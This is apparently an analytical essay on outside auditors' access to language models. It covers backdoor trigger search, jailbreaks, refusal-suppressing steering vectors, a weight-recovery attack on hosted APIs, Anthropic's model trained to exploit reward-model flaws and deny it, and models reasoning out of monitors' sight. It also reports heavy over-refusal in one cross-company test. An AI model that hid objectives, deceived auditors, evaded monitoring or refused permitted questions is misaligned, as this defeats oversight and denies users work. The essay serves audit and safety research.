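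Hidden states should also help when the evidence isn't in the text. If an assistant says it has tested some code, a reader with no record of the tests can't tell whether that is true, because the sentence would be the same either way. The hidden states might differ, and Casper and colleagues cite research in which networks represented something like truth along a single direction. To train a probe for this, an auditor needs labelled examples of the model lying, and a probe trained on staged lies may miss real ones. Sampled text can also work better than hidden states. In the semantic entropy experiments, a classifier on the final hidden state was worse at spotting wrong answers than sampling ten answers and comparing them.

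In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor would need hidden states to conclude that a model does not pander to users' politics. Queries can turn up examples of pandering, but finding none proves little. If no classifier could predict from the hidden states whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adapting its answers to that claim.

In practice this test will rarely give such a clear result. A capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" almost certainly represents the fact somewhere, and finding it with a probe doesn't show that the model acts on it. In AxBench, the linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting a concept but the worst in the table for steering towards it, so a direction that reveals a concept doesn't necessarily control the model's behaviour.

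### Is query access enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argue that query access isn't enough for a rigorous audit, even when the public will only reach the model through an API. They base this on several claims about what queries can't do.

A backdoor triggered by three particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could have any of 10¹⁵ triggers, and trying them all at 1,000 queries a second would take more than 30,000 years. Gradients let an auditor search in a promising direction instead. Losing them matters less for jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that people writing prompts by hand have produced some of the most effective attacks, and that attacks developed with gradients on open models have worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor looking for jailbreaks may therefore need only the weights of another model, not those of the model under test. Another model's weights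 don't help with finding a backdoor, because it exists only in the model where somebody planted it.

Auditors also query the model and its filters as one system. When they get a refusal, they can't always tell which part produced it, and a model may look safe only because of a filter that the provider could later remove. Providers can fix some of this without exposing the model's internals, as Anthropic does when it labels answers that its classifiers have blocked. An audit of the risk to users has to test the whole system anyway, because that is what they use.

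Casper and colleagues also warn that query results can mislead, because they depend on which questions the auditor thought to ask. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. Results were also misleading for Goyal and Daumé's steered models, which looked safe until someone added the jailbreak texts. But a better set of queries was enough to expose them, without deeper access.

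Asking the model to explain itself doesn't replace access to its hidden states, since its explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. The evidence on this point supports Casper and colleagues, though the tools for explaining hidden states have their own problems. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering from sparse autoencoder features after changing how they chose and labelled the features, which suggests that the standard labels often described them poorly.

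The next claim is that queries reveal a fault but not its cause, so developers train on the failed examples and hope the fix generalises. This is true, but it's a weaker reason for giving *outsiders* access, because the developer does the repairs and already has the weights.

Finally, safety training can hide abilities without removing them. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safeguards. If the weights might leak, or the provider sells fine-tuning, an auditor needs to know what the model can do without those safeguards. Queries to the finished product seem unlikely to reveal this. A provider could let auditors test it by fine-tuning the model on the provider's servers, without showing them the weights.

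*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for query access as a minimum, which is compatible with this argument. It adds that queries work on any kind of model and carry less risk than stronger access, but it leaves open when an auditor needs more. Casper and colleagues say that this depends on how much scrutiny the public wants, and that every audit report should at least state what access the auditors had.

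### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic compared levels of access directly. They trained a model to pursue a goal that it wouldn't admit to. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these flaws and deny doing so, and it then also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents.

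Four teams then had about three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how it had been trained.

| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three teams | Weights and training data | Yes, all three |
| One team | API only | No |

Casper and colleagues would predict this result, but it is thin evidence. If exactly one of four equally able teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. That team also lacked both hidden states and training data. The training data included the documents that described the flaws, so searching it was a powerful method that didn't require hidden states. Casper and colleagues would count the data as outside-the-box access, and the exercise supports their case for that access at least as well as their case for looking inside the model.

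Follow-up work by the same researchers makes the comparison even less clear. They found that the model revealed more of its secret when it wrote the *user's* side of a conversation, because it had learned to hide the secret only when writing as the assistant. Ordinary chat APIs don't allow this, but providers could allow it without revealing hidden states. Similarly, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to hide facts and found that prefill was the most effective way to extract them in most of their tests. Where providers have withdrawn prefill, outside auditors have lost one of their best tools for extracting hidden facts, though their access to the model's internals hasn't changed.

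### When the reasoning isn't written down

Hidden states may become more important as models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Evaluators with special access can often read a model's written reasoning, but customers of the strongest models mostly can't. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended reading this reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but called the opportunity fragile and the method imperfect.

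The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, which it presents in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some are weakening faster than they expected. One test measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six.

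A 40-minute problem has many steps, so a model that can solve one without writing out its reasoning could also work through a fairly elaborate plan that never appears in the text. The test doesn't show that any model does this, but it does mean that harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that a model has no hidden plan than it was a year ago.

Losing access to hidden states affects audits before release, and also monitoring during use and the investigation of incidents afterwards, which AISI considers in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* An investigator who has only an agent's commands and a short written plan may never find out why it deleted a database. Stored hidden states might help, but nobody has shown that current probes can read a long calculation that the model doesn't write out, and the states take up a lot of space. At 4,096 numbers per layer, 40 layers and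 two bytes per number, one token takes about 330 kilobytes, so a million-token session would take about 330 gigabytes.

### Opening the model without handing it over

An auditor can learn a great deal from a model's internals without having a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe a research API that runs the auditor's analysis on the provider's servers and returns the results. They also discuss a version in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, which they can inspect freely, and then submit the code to run on the real model and data.

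The difficulty lies in deciding what may come back. Suppose one step inside the model multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix A to give y = Ax. An auditor who receives both x and y for enough positions can line them up as the columns of two matrices and solve

A = Y X⁻¹

If x has 4,096 numbers, 4,096 independent positions are enough, and an ordinary text of a few thousand words contains that many. This attack leaves no unknown change of coordinates, unlike the attack on the final matrix.

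Returning only probe scores still exposes the hidden states if auditors may choose the probes. Each score is a weighted sum of the hidden numbers, so 4,096 different probes on the same position reveal all 4,096 numbers. A safer interface would return only summaries, such as a probe's accuracy over 1,000 prompts. That accuracy is one number, while the hidden states behind it, at 100 tokens per prompt and a single layer, would contain about 410 million. For many audit questions, the summary is what the auditor wanted. But the auditor can't explore with it, and the hidden-objective teams succeeded largely by exploring.

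A provider could take a smaller step by returning complete logits to approved researchers and accepting that its final matrix would leak. This would make SASA and full-vocabulary steering possible and give auditors the last hidden state. It would also give a dishonest researcher better material for copying the model and finding jailbreaks, so it suits named users with volume limits better than the general public.

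Hosted steering and hosted fine-tuning carry little risk of theft, because the weights stay with the provider, but customers could misuse them. A customer who can add any vector can add one that suppresses refusals, which is why Goyal and Daumé are withholding the settings of their own vectors. Fine-tuning on a few examples can do more lasting damage. A provider could offer ordinary customers a few tested vectors that all make the model more cautious, and reserve free choice of vectors for auditors working on a separate copy of the model that serves nobody else.

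Auditors can get the deepest access by working on the developer's machines at its premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditing offers a model for the legal safeguards, with confidentiality clauses, common standards and rules against conflicts of interest. They argue that such auditors need not pose a greater leak risk than staff, and may pose a smaller one, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another. The weakness is that auditors are not fully independent without a legal duty on the company to admit them, because it chooses who comes in and what they see, and can decline to invite a critic back.

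Competitors can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic ran its safety tests on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o and o3, while OpenAI ran its own on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their results that August. They worked through APIs, with some of the usual external filters relaxed, and exchanged no weights or hidden states. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. Such testing is useful because each company found faults in the other's models, but it is unlikely to go much beyond API access, since companies would be especially reluctant to show their hidden states to a rival.

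| Option | What it adds | Risk of theft | Risk of misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete logits for approved users | The last hidden state | Moderate: the final matrix and better copying | Moderate |
| Research API that returns summaries | Tests of any layer | Low if the provider limits the results | Low |
| Research API that returns raw states | Free study of any layer | High | Moderate |
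| Hosted steering with any vector | Intervention at any layer | Low | High for the public, low on a separate copy |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A search for hidden abilities | Low | High for the public, low on a separate copy |
| On-site audit | Almost everything, including documents | Low if nothing leaves the building | Low |
| Exchange between companies | Text with fewer filters | Low | Low |

A research API that returns summaries looks like the best value for routine audits. On-site work makes more sense for the few models whose failure could be catastrophic, and for questions that nobody knows how to turn into code in advance. Restoring prefill for vetted auditors would cost less than either, and a provider could do it immediately.

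### What the law requires

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), whose safety chapter covers the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but it is the standard way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators without success. The people who carry out evaluations should get adequate access, which can include hidden states, gradients and logits "as appropriate", as well as the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

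Signatories also agree that, after release, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API, on their own premises, or on hardware they supply. They promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules.

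This goes well beyond what ordinary customers get, but words like "adequate" and "appropriate" leave the company a lot of discretion. A signatory could plausibly decide that text and written reasoning are adequate for most tests. The AI Act itself gives the European Commission firmer powers to evaluate a model directly or appoint experts to do so, and to demand access through APIs or other technical means, including source code.

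US state laws require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law gives evaluators no right to access, so a company that used none could comply by disclosing that. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it centres on published frameworks and incident reporting.

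Illinois has gone further. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), its new law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How much this helps will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine. They can rely mostly on documents and interviews to check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but to find out whether a model has a hidden objective, they have to test the model itself. The only team in Anthropic's exercise that had to do this through an API failed.
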